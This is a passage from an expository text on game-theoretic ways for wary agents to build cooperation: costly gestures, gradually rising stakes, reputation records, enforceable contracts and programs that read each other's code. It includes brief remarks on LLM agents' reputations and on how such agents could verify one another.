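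Suppose each agent thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the other is an assurance type. In a single game, an assurance type would not cooperate at this belief, because it needs a chance of at least 1/2 to break even. Suppose also that agents take cooperation in the first round as proof of good motives, and that assurance types cooperate in the second round only with partners who cooperated in the first. The table shows each type's expected payoff over both rounds.

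| First-round stakes α | Assurance type cooperates first | Assurance type defects first | Selfish type cooperates first | Selfish type defects first | Who cooperates first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.20 | Both types |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Assurance types only |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 | Neither type |

When α is 0.3, selfish agents also cooperate in the first round so that they can exploit their partners in the second, so first-round cooperation doesn't reveal an agent's motives. When α is 3, cooperating in the first round is too risky even for assurance types. When α is 1, a selfish agent does better by exploiting its partner immediately, while an assurance type does better by cooperating because it gains less from exploitation.

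If *t* now stands for the initial probability that the partner is an assurance type, and *t* is below 1/2, the gesture works when its size, α, is between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Some suitable value exists however low *t* is, a point Kydd has emphasised in later work. But the range narrows as *t* falls, from 0.67–2 when *t* is 1/3 to 0.20–0.25 when *t* is 1/10, so agents that distrust each other deeply have to judge the size of the gesture almost exactly.

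Kydd's condition can also fail. Suppose a selfish agent gained more than 6, instead of 2, from exploiting a cooperator in the second round. With t at 1/3, the selfish agent would then imitate an assurance type at any stakes the assurance type would accept. A test in small transactions therefore can't rule out an exploiter who is waiting for an unusually large prize.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 participants, mostly students, who were paid according to their assigned type. Assurance types made fewer than 60% of the cooperative gestures when α was 0.2 and nearly 85% when it was 2. As the model predicts, pairs of assurance types were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

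But they cooperated much less than predicted. When t was 1/3, pairs of assurance types failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even with α between 0.4 and 1. Yoder and Haynes chose conditions to favour cooperation, so the model probably makes reassurance look easier than it is. Reassurance would be even harder outside the laboratory, where nobody tells people the value of t or their partner's possible payoffs.

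### Starting small

If a single gesture is hard to judge, the shopkeeper can start with a small consignment and increase it after each honest trip. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled agents that build trust this way, by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful work, and described when such an agent gains by exploiting its reputation.

In Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners jointly choose the stakes of their relationship and how these change over time. In the best equilibria, the partners generally start small, and exploiters soon reveal themselves. Two good partners can come to cooperate however pessimistic they were at the start. Exploiters reveal themselves more slowly in Watson's earlier model, from 1999, which puts strong limits on the arrangements that partners might want to renegotiate.

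Raising the stakes also gives an exploiter a reason to wait. Suppose he values a gain on the next trip at δ times the same gain now. If the consignment grows by a factor of *g* each trip, he does better to wait one more trip before stealing when δg > 1. If consignments grow by 50% per trip, an exploiter whose δ is 0.5 steals the first one, because 0.5 × 1.5 is 0.75. One whose δ is 0.9 waits, because 0.9 × 1.5 is 1.35. Any honest earnings in the meantime make waiting more attractive still. The schedule therefore exposes impatient exploiters early, but patient ones behave honestly until the consignments stop growing.

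The shopkeeper can limit the damage by raising the stakes slowly. Suppose she earns half the value of every consignment that the seller handles honestly. If the consignments double from 1 to 64 and he steals the last, she earns 31.5 and then loses 64. If they rise by 1 each time from 1 to 10 and he steals the last, she earns 22.5 and then loses 10. In the second case, she ends up 12.5 ahead even though the seller was an exploiter and she never learned his motives.

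Caution can also waste good opportunities. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) compared a repeated trust game that had three levels of trust (none, low and full) with one that had only none and full. In the basic version, a trustor who kept her money got 24. Low trust gave her 32 if the trustee was honest and 20 if he wasn't, so she risked 4 to gain 8. Full trust gave her 56 or nothing, so she risked 24 to gain 32. In theory, trustors should start low and raise the level after each honest response, and the largest group of participants did.

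The lower levels raised the players' combined earnings in only one of four comparisons. In that one, some trustees were computer programs that always cheated, and trust paid the trustor relatively little, so many trustors who had to choose between full trust and none chose none. In the other three, most trustors were willing to trust fully from the start, so small first steps either didn't help or reduced earnings. Kartal and colleagues suggest that charitable lenders who begin with very small loans may also be starting too small.

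Starting small can also deter cheating when a cheat can easily find new partners. Ghosh and Ray (2023) describe relationships in which cooperation grows gradually, so an agent that cheats has to start again with someone else at a low level of cooperation. But two partners who are confident in each other would rather skip the slow start, and if everyone does so, cheats no longer lose anything by moving on. Ghosh and Ray find that uncertainty about the partner's patience can solve this problem because it gives each pair its own reason to start slowly.

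### Reputation

Reputation lets an agent base its decision on how its partner treated others. Suppose the seller works for a different shop on every trip, and each shopkeeper knows only what the seller did the last time someone trusted him. Lie-Panis and Hilbe study this kind of game in *Investing in cooperation*. If being trusted is worth *B* to the trustee and honesty reduces this by *C*, he stays honest when δ ≥ C/B. In the standard trust game, B is 4 (he gets 5 instead of 1) and C is 2, so δ must be at least 0.5. The threshold is the same for a permanent partner who plays grim trigger, because the record links the seller's many short encounters into one long relationship.

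A shopkeeper deciding whether to trust someone doesn't need to know whether he is honest out of kindness, guilt or greed. She only needs to think there is more than a one in three chance that he is patient enough to protect his record. But she does have to verify that the record is accurate and belongs to him. If other shopkeepers distrust every newcomer, he cannot build a record. Lie-Panis and Hilbe show that universal distrust is always an equilibrium in their basic model.

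Records can be incomplete. Suppose that each time a seller cheats, others find out only with probability *v*, and that once they do, nobody trusts him again. With the standard payoffs, he gains nothing by cheating if *v* is at least (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is the same as the lowest safe rate of checking a permanent partner, and is 11% when δ is 0.9. Quite a poor system of records can therefore deter a patient seller, provided that he can't escape a bad record by changing his name.

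Trust can encourage dishonesty when cheating seldom shows up in the records. *Trust and Trustworthiness in an Economy with Heterogeneous Individuals* (Katuščák and Slemrod, 2006) models an economy where honest pairs may stay together but cheats have to look for new partners, and so meet strangers more often. If those strangers can't see a cheat's past conduct, a more trusting population helps cheats more than it helps honest people. If past conduct is easy to see, even trusting strangers avoid known cheats, so greater trust rewards honesty. Undetected cheats also harm everyone else with a clean record, because people deciding whom to trust can't tell them apart.

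Agents can sometimes make themselves more trustworthy. In Lie-Panis and Hilbe's extended model, an agent can pay once to make honesty permanently easier, as when a seller buys a cart that helps them deliver on time. Suppose being trusted is worth 1 and honesty costs 0.9. An agent with a δ of 0.75 would cheat, but if it could reduce the cost of honesty to 0.5, it would pay up to 0.75 to do so and then stay honest. When others can see the investment, it may also signal patience, since it is worthwhile only over a long period.

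A reputation can be useful without being one for kindness. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, revisited a model in which a chain store never fights its competitors. They showed that if competitors are slightly unsure of the store's payoffs, fighting early can be worthwhile because it builds a reputation for toughness. Agents with a reputation for retaliating may be safe to deal with only as long as their partners can hurt them.

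A language model's reputation for one kind of cooperation may be a poor guide to whether it will cooperate in other ways. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, publicity made GPT-5.6 Sol more generous, except when a partner's survival was at stake. It is also unclear whose reputation an LLM agent has, because a company can replace the model or rewrite its instructions while keeping the same name. The earlier record is then that of a different agent.

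### Enforceable contracts

A contract can make cooperation the better choice for agents that neither care about each other nor expect to meet again. In a single prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, a contract might subtract a penalty *f* from a defector's payoff. Against a cooperator, an agent then gets 5 − *f* by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so cooperating is better if *f* is more than 2. Against a defector, it gets 1 − *f* by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so *f* only needs to be more than 1. A penalty above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does.

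An agent that relies on a contract must be sure that a third party can establish what happened and collect the penalty. If a court punishes only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 4 to deter a breach. If it punishes one in ten, the penalty has to be above 20, which is more than a seller who owns only 10 can pay. The shopkeeper could ask the seller for a deposit, but that requires trusting whoever holds it.

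Courts often see only the result. Suppose an honest seller comes back with too little money on 20% of his trips because trade was slow, while a dishonest one always does. Cheating then raises the chance of a penalty for coming back with too little by 80 percentage points, so the penalty must be more than 2.5 to deter it. With a penalty just above 2.5, an honest seller pays about 0.5 per trip on average and keeps about 2.5, which is more than the 1 he would get without the deal. If honest trips fail 60% of the time, the penalty must be above 5, which costs him more than 3 per trip on average. He would refuse to sign unless the shopkeeper paid him more.

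Contracts also leave out parts of the work. A seller who must return half of his takings can neglect the display, offend customers or sell only what is easy to sell, all without breaking the contract. The less of the work the contract covers, the more the shopkeeper depends on the seller's motives.

The same limit applies to language models. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, payments for sharing information raised o3's output. These payments were a simple contract that a computer could enforce, and it was easy to write because the system recorded every transfer. A payment for useful advice would require someone to judge whether the advice was useful.

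### Programs that read each other

Software agents have an option that people lack, which is to show a partner the procedure that will make their decision. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considers two players who each submit a program to play a single game for them. Each program can read the other's code before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this program:

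*If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one submits anything else, the other defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Two entirely selfish players can therefore cooperate in a single round without knowing anything about each other's motives. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, as with programs that receive a similarity score.

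Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for such programs, so they can sustain very unequal outcomes as well as fair ones. The players still have to agree on an outcome, and two firms with different ideas of fairness could submit programs that punish each other.

The identity test is also brittle. If two programmers have the same idea but name a variable differently, their programs will defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its partner and copy what it does, but two programs that simulate each other would never finish. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that, with a small probability, say 1%, cooperates without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates its partner's response to it and copies that response. The chain of simulations then ends after about 100 steps on average. Two such programs always cooperate, while a program that always defects gets only 1.04 on average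 against one of them.

All of this requires each player to verify that the code shown is the code that will run, and that nobody can intervene afterwards. Players who can't inspect the machine running the programs must trust its operator.

With LLM agents, reading the code isn't enough. Their code includes the numbers that make up the language model, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do in a negotiation. Two agents could check that they are exact copies by comparing both the numbers and their instructions. They could instead hand the decision to two short programs that both sides can read, if the decision is simple enough to write down, such as choosing between "cooperate" and "defect". Deciding whether a partner's work was good is usually too complicated for that, so the programs would need a judge that both sides trust.
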